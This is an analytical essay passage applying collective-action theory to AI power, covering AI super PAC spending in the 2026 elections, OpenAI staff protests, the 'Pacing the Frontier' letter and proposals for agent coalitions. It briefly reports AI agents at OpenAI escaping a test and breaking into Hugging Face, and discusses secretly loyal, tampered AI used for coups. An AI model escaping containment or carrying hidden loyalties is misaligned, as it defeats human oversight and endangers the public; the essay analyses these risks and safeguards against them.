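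Voters who want AI regulation may not choose a candidate because of it. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, reported by Fortune (2026), found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Later exit polls suggest that it came to matter more. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of the results, they found that AI and data centres were a decisive or central issue for 56% of voters. That figure combines AI with data centres, however, and a voter who worries about electricity bills may have no opinion on safety rules for AI laboratories.

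### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He then ran for the open congressional seat in New York's 12th district, which covers much of central Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary normally decides who represents it.

Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. By February its Democratic arm had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages criticising him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration enforcement agency ICE. This was a far better line of attack among Manhattan Democrats than his support for AI regulation. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and noted that Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, had donated to the group attacking him.

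AI money also supported him. Anthropic employees gave his campaign $168,500, and one of the company's researchers gave $50,000 to a separate super PAC that backed him. Public First then spent about $15 million to support him, while Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. Estimates vary, and Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

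Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who thought Leading the Future stayed quiet afterwards because it knew it was not responsible. The group that supported Bores also spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. If a side's chance of winning equalled its share of the money, as in Esteban and Ray's model, he would have had a 65% chance. But this calculation leaves out the candidates' own campaigns, reputations and other supporters.

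Even if the money did defeat Bores, the seat did not go to an opponent of AI regulation. The money may have frightened legislators elsewhere, which was the purpose of the crypto industry's strategy. The spending also cost the network future donations. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that another prominent donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

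### Few contested races in November

On 29 October, five days before the general election, Sledge reported that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still held $34 million in cash. Most of its general-election spending went to safe seats.

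The final share was probably higher, because the network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, much of it in the last weeks of the campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to White (2026) in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and the $4.8 million equals about 6% of that. White also found that 72% of combined AI and crypto money went to competitive contests. This does not contradict Sledge, since her figure includes primaries and more than two-thirds of the money came from crypto.

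NDTV Profit gives the fullest totals for the two networks. These totals exceed White's $79 million, probably because she counts only direct spending on congressional races and because Public First supplied its own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
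| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

The number of winners is a poor measure of what the money achieved. A super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who will win anyway, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains in discussing the crypto industry. Candidates backed by Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First had fewer winners, but they included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

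Democrats won across the country in November, including in places where AI money played no part, so the results are hard to read as a public verdict on AI. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him. Republicans backed by either network did badly, including a candidate in Alabama whom Public First had supported with $960,000 in his primary. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, Republicans who favoured safeguards should have done better, so their losses suggest that party mattered more.

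### How well Olson's theory fits

Leading the Future organised quickly, as Olson would have predicted. A few people raised tens of millions of dollars within months. They had good reason to, because an investor with $5 billion in AI companies recovers a $50 million gift if more favourable laws raise the value of those companies by 1%.

Even within the industry, most of the companies that could benefit let others pay. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia would all find it easier to comply with one national set of rules than with fifty state ones, but the Los Angeles Times does not list any of them among the network's donors. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through its own groups. A few large members seem to be paying for the whole group, although the other companies have their own lobbyists and may have wanted to avoid the publicity.

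Supporters of regulation also organised, but this did not disprove Olson. They numbered in the tens of millions, yet their largest network got half of its nonprofit's money from one company, Anthropic. Carson said that Leading the Future was "the forcing function" for his own group, so the industry's donors may have provoked the opposition that outspent them. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the public had a well-funded ally only while the company's aims overlapped with the public's.

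Public First's concerns only partly overlapped with voters' concerns. It campaigned for AI safety rules, while many voters were angrier about data centres. NDTV Profit describes both networks as enthusiastic promoters of AI. Yet voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. These results are probably the industry's clearest defeat, because the votes did not also involve party labels or candidates' personalities.

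Public hostility also seems to have limited what the industry could do with its money. Leading the Future's strategists planned from the start to run advertisements about subjects other than AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that praised a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Such advertisements may help elect a friendly candidate, but they do not persuade anyone to want less regulation or guarantee that the candidate will stay friendly. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

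Another explanation for the network's absence from contested races is that it considered primaries a better place to spend, because candidates there need help becoming known and have not settled their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That makes sense, since fewer people vote in primaries and an advertisement can make more difference. But it does not explain why the network still had $31 million in reserve after most of the primaries, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July, or why it finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. The network may have been saving for 2028, when it intends to spend again, or it may have found that its support no longer helped candidates much in close races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in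 politics was clearly not working.

### Why a vote is cheap

Voting is a form of collective action, and in principle people can free ride on it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race, and every result between 45% and 55% for one candidate is equally likely. One more vote then has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of deciding the outcome. A voter who would gain $1,000 from his candidate's victory can expect to gain about three cents by voting, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station.

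But voting takes so little time and effort that a little concern for other people can justify it. If he values the victory at just $1 for each of the district's 750,000 residents, his vote is worth another $25. The same arithmetic makes a mildly altruistic person willing to join a safe march. Many people also vote out of habit or duty, and to take AI into account they only need to find out where the candidates stand.

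The state also does most of the organising, since it pays for the polling stations, sets the date and counts the votes. The secret ballot makes it difficult to punish people for how they voted, and each investor has only one vote, regardless of how much advertising they buy.

Advertisements about other subjects exploit the one effort still required of voters, finding out what a candidate would do about AI and who is paying to elect him. An obedient AI could answer both questions in seconds, but its owner would have to care enough to ask. Even a well-informed voter has to choose between a few candidates who differ on many issues, so agreement about taxes or abortion may lead him to support one whose AI policy he dislikes.

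Elections are also infrequent, and companies can lobby on every bill between them. AI-written messages to officials might make it easier for the public to lobby too, but a company can still hire people to follow a bill full time. Finding out whether dispersed interests win in the end requires looking at the laws governments pass.

### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known attempt to do this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted each change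 within four years.

Average citizens' support for a policy change, considered alone, was a good predictor of whether it happened. But their support made almost no difference once Gilens and Page also accounted for support among the affluent and interest groups. Going from the lowest level of support to the highest raised the estimated chance of adoption by 3 percentage points for average citizens, 76 for the affluent and 56 for interest groups. Business groups also had more influence than mass-membership groups such as unions. These results are close to what Olson would have expected.

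The critics' main objection is that the rich and the average citizen usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That is a small advantage, not the complete domination that many news reports inferred from Gilens and Page's study. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Bashir added that the study's model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines policy.

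Gilens and Page had recognised that average citizens often get what they want, but they did not count this as influence when it happened only because richer people wanted the same thing. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one the government is responding to. The majority view in each group also doesn't show how strongly people feel, and the rich may win more often on the issues they care about most.

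The study's affluent people had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012, so they were much closer to the average citizen than to a donor who can give $25 million. The data end before 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* opened the way for super PACs. The most relevant finding for AI may be that American government is slow to change any policy. Even when 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only 43% of the time.

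After the elections, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes, so the industry does not need a majority to block it. This threshold helps whoever prefers the existing law, but the industry's main demand is a new law, a national framework that would override state laws. The Senate had already stripped one such provision from a bill, and another attempt would normally need the same 60 votes.

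## Company staff as a small group with leverage

An AI company's engineers can stop work without anyone's permission, while a law on AI may need 60 votes in the Senate. The dominant actor in the $1 billion example acts alone, but a real one would need enough engineers, and perhaps soldiers and officials, to keep cooperating.

The number of staff refusals needed to stop a dominant AI actor depends on the task. A strike needs enough people that the employer cannot carry on, whereas one person can ruin a secret plan by revealing it. Suppose 100 people know of a plan and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If only three people know, the chance is about 86%.

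### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. Late on Sunday, former Twitch head Emmett Shear became interim chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, hired Altman to lead its AI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023). On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023).

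The directors held out at first, but by the night of Tuesday 21 November they had agreed to Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats on the board, though he did not immediately rejoin it.

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. A planned deal would let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01 per cent stake was worth $8.6 million. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, and his return was the most likely way to save it.

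Rescuing the share price was a collective good for every employee with shares. Yet hardly anyone left the signing to others, probably because they had so little to gain by not signing. According to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, the letter said that Microsoft had places for all OpenAI employees, so even those who had to carry out their threat to leave would have had jobs. An employee with $1 million in shares could expect to gain $100 by signing if his name raised the chance of saving their value by only one in 10,000.

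The size of the group also protected the signatories, because the board could have fired one critic but not 747. As the list grew, employees who hadn't signed became conspicuous, and they would be working for Altman if he won. The Sun Journal reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed on Monday after voting on Friday to remove Altman. Because of these pressures, the 747 signatures are poor evidence of how many employees thought the board was wrong.

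The staff also had powerful allies. OpenAI's investors were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The revolt therefore does not show that employees can defeat their company's investors.

Staff who have leverage over a company may not use it to restrain the company's leader. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but the staff used their leverage to reverse its decision. Whether or not the directors had good reasons, a dominant AI actor whose employees owned valuable shares could benefit from the same kind of loyalty.

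### A statement without a threat

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 within a week. A week before publication, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories warned that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

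The lab employees who signed the open letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this helped attract so many signatures, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he believes deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

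Signing required very little of employees. Nobody promised to resign or stop work. The names were public, but they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so many employees were agreeing with their bosses. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by publication.

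The companies had a reason to be friendly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by racing ahead, whatever the others do, although all might prefer a slower race. A government that slowed all of them at once would solve this problem, but a strike at one company would not, because its rivals would carry on. The signatories work at several rival companies and could in principle stop work together, but they did not threaten to.

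In 2023, OpenAI's staff made a demand that a few directors could meet overnight, and nearly all of them threatened to quit if the directors refused. *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to develop tools that did not exist, and governments faced no penalty for refusing.

Four months later, AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though the Democrats would take control of both chambers in January. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It had also encouraged AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

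Some companies acted on their own. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January. The Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it also plans to test a 14-day wait between finishing a model and using it in research on future ones. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has let in evaluators on somewhat similar terms and proposed a measure of progress that might help with pacing. Critics want much more, and Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

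The statement probably deserves little credit for this. Amodei signed it himself and could have delayed the training without it. The Hugging Face break-in and the elections also put pressure on the companies in the same months. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could matter later, because an engineer who is thinking of refusing dangerous work now knows the names of more than a thousand people who share at least some of his concerns.

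### The cost of speaking up

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

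Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Wang called on the remaining employees to take a stand and warned that others might be next.

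Whoever is right, other employees may now expect to pay more for speaking up. Game theorists use a model called the volunteer's dilemma to study such decisions. Suppose one disclosure is enough to stop a dangerous plan. Stopping it is worth *b* to each insider, and whoever speaks pays *c*. If all *n* insiders follow the same strategy, each is willing to leave it to chance only when the probability that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody speaks is then

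(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If the harm from speaking is a tenth of what stopping the plan is worth to the speaker, the probability that no one speaks is 1% with two insiders and just under 10% with a hundred. If the harm is nine-tenths of that value, the probabilities are 81% and 90%. Free riding makes the larger group less likely to speak, as Olson would expect, but the threat of retaliation makes a much bigger difference. Large groups are bad at keeping secrets mainly because they are more likely to include someone who will speak whatever the others do.

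Shares can also discourage resistance. They gave OpenAI's staff a reason to rebel in 2023, but an employee who expects bad news to lower the share price has a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Employees who have sold their shares can better afford to resign, while those who still hold them may lose money if they expose a problem.

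Staff have sometimes changed a company's plans. In 2018, Google employees pressured the company into withdrawing from Project Maven, an AI programme of the US Defense Department. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites research attributing such successes to a shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent, but sees signs that resistance to military work has since weakened.

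In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to loosen limits on military AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let it use the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* (2026). The employees needed both companies to refuse, because a refusal at one achieves little if a rival accepts the work.

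Employees can also influence companies without organising, by choosing where to work. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This account is favourable to Anthropic, but it is plausible as long as companies compete for scarce researchers.

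### Replacing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could make those researchers unnecessary, along with the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on. Even dictators have relied on other people, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what a leader can do. An AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that limit. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

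The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the argument was made, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. The AI might be openly loyal to a leader because an institution's rules put his orders first, or secretly loyal because someone had tampered with its training. Either kind of loyalty becomes most dangerous once governments and armed forces rely on the AI. A few people might also keep the most powerful systems for themselves. A leader would not have to replace everyone with AI, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

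Inside an AI company, the engineers who train a model are well placed to notice tampering. If AI did their work, a chief executive could have it build a successor secretly loyal to him, and nobody else would need to know. In Olson's terms, these engineers are an intermediate group, small enough for its members to notice who takes part. Without them, resistance would fall to the latent group of millions of AI holders, each with far less influence and far less reason to act.

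Partial automation might strengthen the remaining staff before full automation made them powerless. Suppose a company needs 1,000 researchers, and AI then takes over nine-tenths of their work. If the company still needs people for the last tenth, 100 people can stop it, and 100 people can organise more easily than 1,000. But the leader can also choose 100 people more carefully and reward them more generously. Paying 770 employees $1 million each would cost him $770 million, compared with $10 million for ten employees. Once AI could do the last tenth of the work too, he would no longer need to pay any of them.

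According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. How close they are is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking advanced. Employees who want the option of slowing down have less reason to exaggerate.

Many observers shortened their forecasts after a METR report in November on the acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thought some of them had overreacted and noted that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks. A researcher who gets twice as much done with AI may still be essential, so faster research does not by itself make people dispensable. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety-related work and intends to add more than 100 others, so it evidently still needs people for that work.

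### What would still limit a leader

A company with no human engineers would still need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Forethought replies that robots could eventually do physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but acknowledges that robots will need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

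Until then, these workers could refuse to help, but they would find it harder to act together than engineers do. They work for many employers in many countries, and someone at a power station cannot tell which orders his electricity helps carry out. A strike at a chip factory would also leave the dominant actor with the chips he already had.

A company also needs customers, but ordinary customers have the usual free-rider problem. Someone who cancels a subscription loses a useful service and costs the company almost nothing. A government is a more powerful customer, unless the dominant actor runs it. Courts can order a company to stop if officials are willing to enforce the order, but they would have no way to enforce it if AI loyal to the dominant actor had replaced those officials.

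A more direct safeguard is AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, and so does not obey every order. Forethought recommends such AI but recognises the difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal. Overcautious AI would also be less useful, which would give leaders an excuse to remove its restrictions. Some employees already have access to versions of AI models with few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand the same access.

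Copies of a single AI model would also tend to obey or refuse together. They would have no free-rider problem, but a leader who found an argument that persuaded one copy would have persuaded them all. Soldiers are harder to win over as a group because they differ from one another.

Forethought has good reason to propose that armed forces obtain AI from several suppliers. If a leader needed five independent systems to obey an unlawful order, and each had a 10% chance of obeying, the leader's chance of success would be 1 in 100,000. With five copies of the same system, it might be as high as 10%. Real systems would probably share some weaknesses, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

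Forethought also recommends audits for hidden loyalties, security measures that apply to senior executives, and reviews of how companies use AI internally. It says several people should share control of military AI and governments should supervise the leading developers more closely. A leader seeking power could remove many of these safeguards, but other powerful people would have reason to resist if this also reduced their own power.

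Safeguards of this kind protect everyone, but someone has to demand them. AI companies' staff are well placed to do so while their employers still need them. The Writers Guild similarly used its strike to win limits on AI that protected its power to strike again. Company staff could start by demanding independent audits for hidden loyalties. A chief executive could agree to these without waiting for Congress, and would lose much less ground to competitors than by pausing development.

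## A proposal for personal AI agents that form coalitions

An AI company's employees already know one another, but millions of AI holders would first have to find each other. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that personal AI agents do this for them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap enough, a polluter and his neighbours could reach a deal that suited them all without regulation. Such deals are rare because of *transaction costs*, the expense of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Within a group, these are largely the same as Olson's organising costs. Krier expects AI to cut them drastically, so that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies.

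### How 10,000 residents would bargain with a factory

In Krier's example, a factory wants to increase its emissions. A single resident of a poor neighbourhood has little bargaining power, but the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a joint price for accepting the pollution. Krier says the agents "solve the collective action problem instantly" and in effect become a digital union.

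Each agent would first have to learn what its owner wants, through conversations, adjustable settings and observing his choices over time. It might learn that he tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or that his child has asthma. Krier concedes that the agent's understanding of its owner would never be perfect. He suggests cryptographic methods that would let agents combine people's preferences without revealing any one person's. The agents would find one another through shared protocols, and in large cases a single agent could speak for a whole neighbourhood or city.

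Krier uses another example, about homeowners and a developer, to explain how to set a joint price. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks someone who exaggerates gains nothing and may lose the deal. This is true only if an owner's figure cannot affect the price. That condition would hold if, for instance, the factory offered each resident $400 and the software only counted how many would accept.

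But if everyone has to accept, a single refusal stops the deal. Even if each resident had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting more than $400, the chance that all 10,000 would accept would be about one in 22,000.

Krier proposes several remedies for such holdouts. People who repeatedly demand absurd prices could lose voting weight, or pay a regular fee based on the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who priced his consent at $10 million would owe $100,000 annually. A group that blocked a project might also have to compensate everyone who lost by it. These rules could deter holdouts only if the coalition had authority over them. Krier says that membership can be voluntary, and a holdout will not volunteer to pay a fee. He could stay outside and block the project without paying, unless someone had already taken away his veto.

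### Who has to pay whom

Krier's rules deal mainly with holdouts, who ask for too much, and less with free riders, who contribute too little. Whether the residents have a free-rider problem at all depends on who starts with the legal right.

Suppose each resident would put up with the pollution for $300, and the factory needs their consent. If it pays them $400 each, every resident gains $100. The factory can limit payment to those who sign, so nobody gains by leaving it to others to sign. Apart from the holdouts, the problem is solved once the agents have found everyone and agreed on a price.

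Now suppose the law lets the factory pollute, and the factory would stop for $1 million. Every resident would be better off paying $100 to avoid $300 of harm. But one resident's $100 raises the chance of success by only one in 10,000, which is worth three cents to him.

Krier recognises that society has to decide who starts with the right, and he would leave that decision to existing law and democratic politics. He writes that the bargaining works either way and that the choice affects who ends up richer. This is plausible for a dispute between two neighbours, but with 10,000 residents the choice also determines whether anyone has a selfish reason to pay.

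AI holders facing a dominant actor are in the position of the residents who have to raise the money. In the earlier example, a $100 million campaign would secure the freedom of a million people who each value it at $1,000. Suppose organising them costs another $50 per person, and AI cuts this to five cents. If everyone gives $100, each person is $899.95 better off instead of $850. But at either organising cost, a $100 gift returns its giver only a tenth of a cent.

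The saving does make a coalition easier to start. Organising the million people would cost $50,000 instead of $50 million, so a small charity or one rich enthusiast could fund it. But even after the million AI holders agreed on a plan, each would prefer that the others pay for it.

Krier also describes the agents as a coordination device, because they let people act on shared signals instead of guessing what everyone else will do. Game theorists call the result a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody gains by ignoring his signal. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who ignores a red light may crash. But a person who ignores a signal to give $100 is nearly $100 better off. To make him pay, the agents would need a binding contract, and he has no selfish reason to let his agent sign one.

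Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. The researchers had hoped that superintelligent AI would remove transaction costs, so that voluntary contracts would pay for these goods, but they found free riding surprisingly hard to avoid. They calculate that even if 100 million people could each gain $900 from a $1 payment, a one-off pledge that took effect when 90% had signed would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts.

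They also point out that people might change their own values to avoid being asked to pay. An AI holder could instead tell an obedient agent to report that he hardly minds who rules. A fee based on the value he claims would then make things worse, since it would reward him for claiming very little.

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds, so a voluntary scheme may still work.

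### When cheap organisation is enough

Long before there were AI agents, people hoped that technology would help large groups organise. In *Which Public Goods Are Endangered?* (2003), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin reexamined Olson's theory in light of new communication technology. Olson's assumptions about communication were reasonable in 1965, but the internet had since made it much cheaper to organise a large group and easier to notice what its members did. Large groups might therefore no longer be at such a disadvantage.

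A later Facebook campaign was a good test of what easy organising can achieve. For *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich studied the records of 1.2 million people who had joined a group opposing the violence in Darfur. The vast majority gave no money and recruited nobody. Donations came to about $90,000, or roughly eight cents per member, which left the organiser very little to spend. Free riding may not be the whole explanation, since some members may have given elsewhere and others probably never cared very much.

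In *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting in markets too. They also expect new problems, including congestion and less transparent prices. They say evidence is still needed to tell whether people will be better off overall.

Making it easier to organise should be enough to get people to act together when members can keep the gains to themselves and a court will enforce the contract. For example, agents could bring 10,000 households together to buy electricity, and the supplier would give the discount only to those who signed. It should also be enough when everyone is willing to act as long as the others do. Customers may want to leave a dominant AI supplier for a network that is useful only if many people join, and their agents could move them all on the same day. Krier expects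 people to start with much smaller matters, such as an office thermostat or the division of household chores. These involve few people and small stakes, so the effort of negotiating is often the main obstacle.

Very small contributions are another favourable case. Suppose a defence needs only $10,000, or one cent from each of a million people. A holder would still get back only a tenth of what he gave, which is too little if he is purely selfish. But he would be willing to give if he valued a stranger's dollar a hundred-thousandth as much as his own, whereas to give $100 he had to value it about a tenth as much. He could also let his agent make such payments without consulting him, which would save him trouble worth more than a cent.

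Agents might make larger contributions worthwhile by punishing people who don't pay. Krier mentions reputation systems as a way to enforce contracts. Suppose a person's agent deals with 600 others in a year, and each of them charges non-contributors 20 cents extra. Refusing to give $100 would then cost him $120. This would be a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, without an organisation to run it. But a seller who dropped the surcharge would win the non-contributors' business. If the dominant actor controlled the payment system, he could also impose a surcharge on contributors.

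### When the other side can break the deal

Private bargains work partly because courts can enforce them. No court stands above a ruler, so he can promise not to abuse his power and then break the promise. Krier takes this objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu and admits it is tricky. He replies that public records of prices and offers would make theft and bribery more politically damaging, and that AI could audit government spending and look for corruption. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party, for instance, would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

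Openness of this kind helps as long as voters and courts can punish whoever is caught. A dominant actor who no longer needed their cooperation could disclose everything he had taken without being punished. The system's records might also help him, because data on how much each person would pay to resist would identify his likely opponents. Krier's privacy methods would have to keep that data from the company running the agents as well as from the neighbours.

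Easier bargaining also helps a dominant actor buy people off one at a time. Suppose the actor needs the consent of most of the million people. Each of them values freedom at $1,000, but a person whose answer has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome gains by selling consent for anything over a tenth of a cent. The actor could buy everyone's consent for one cent each, or $10,000 in total. Negotiating a million separate deals used to be far too expensive, but AI agents could do it in an afternoon. A coalition could prevent this if its members agreed to sell only as a group and it could hold them to that agreement.

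It would need a state for that. Krier accepts this and does not consider it a flaw. In his scheme, the state continues to define property, enforce contracts and protect people from violence, while agents take over much of the bargaining that regulators now do badly. Automated escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have done their part, could replace some lawsuits and protects money people have already put in, but it gives nobody a reason to contribute.

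Krier also says that agents can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen, because such a person does not want to bargain. The same is true of someone who intends to seize the state. Krier assigns these threats to government, so it would be unfair to fault his proposal for not stopping them, but the proposal cannot support Altman's hope that many people with AI would stop a tyrant by themselves.

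The agents would also depend on the companies that supply them. Krier wants the law to set the outer limits on what an agent may do, the supplier to set terms of service within those limits, and the user to direct the agent within those terms. A supplier could stop its agents from discussing subjects it thought would harm its brand. By the same right, it could presumably keep them out of a coalition against itself. Krier expects dissatisfied customers to switch to a competitor, which works if a competitor still offers agents that are about as good.

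### Better agents for richer people

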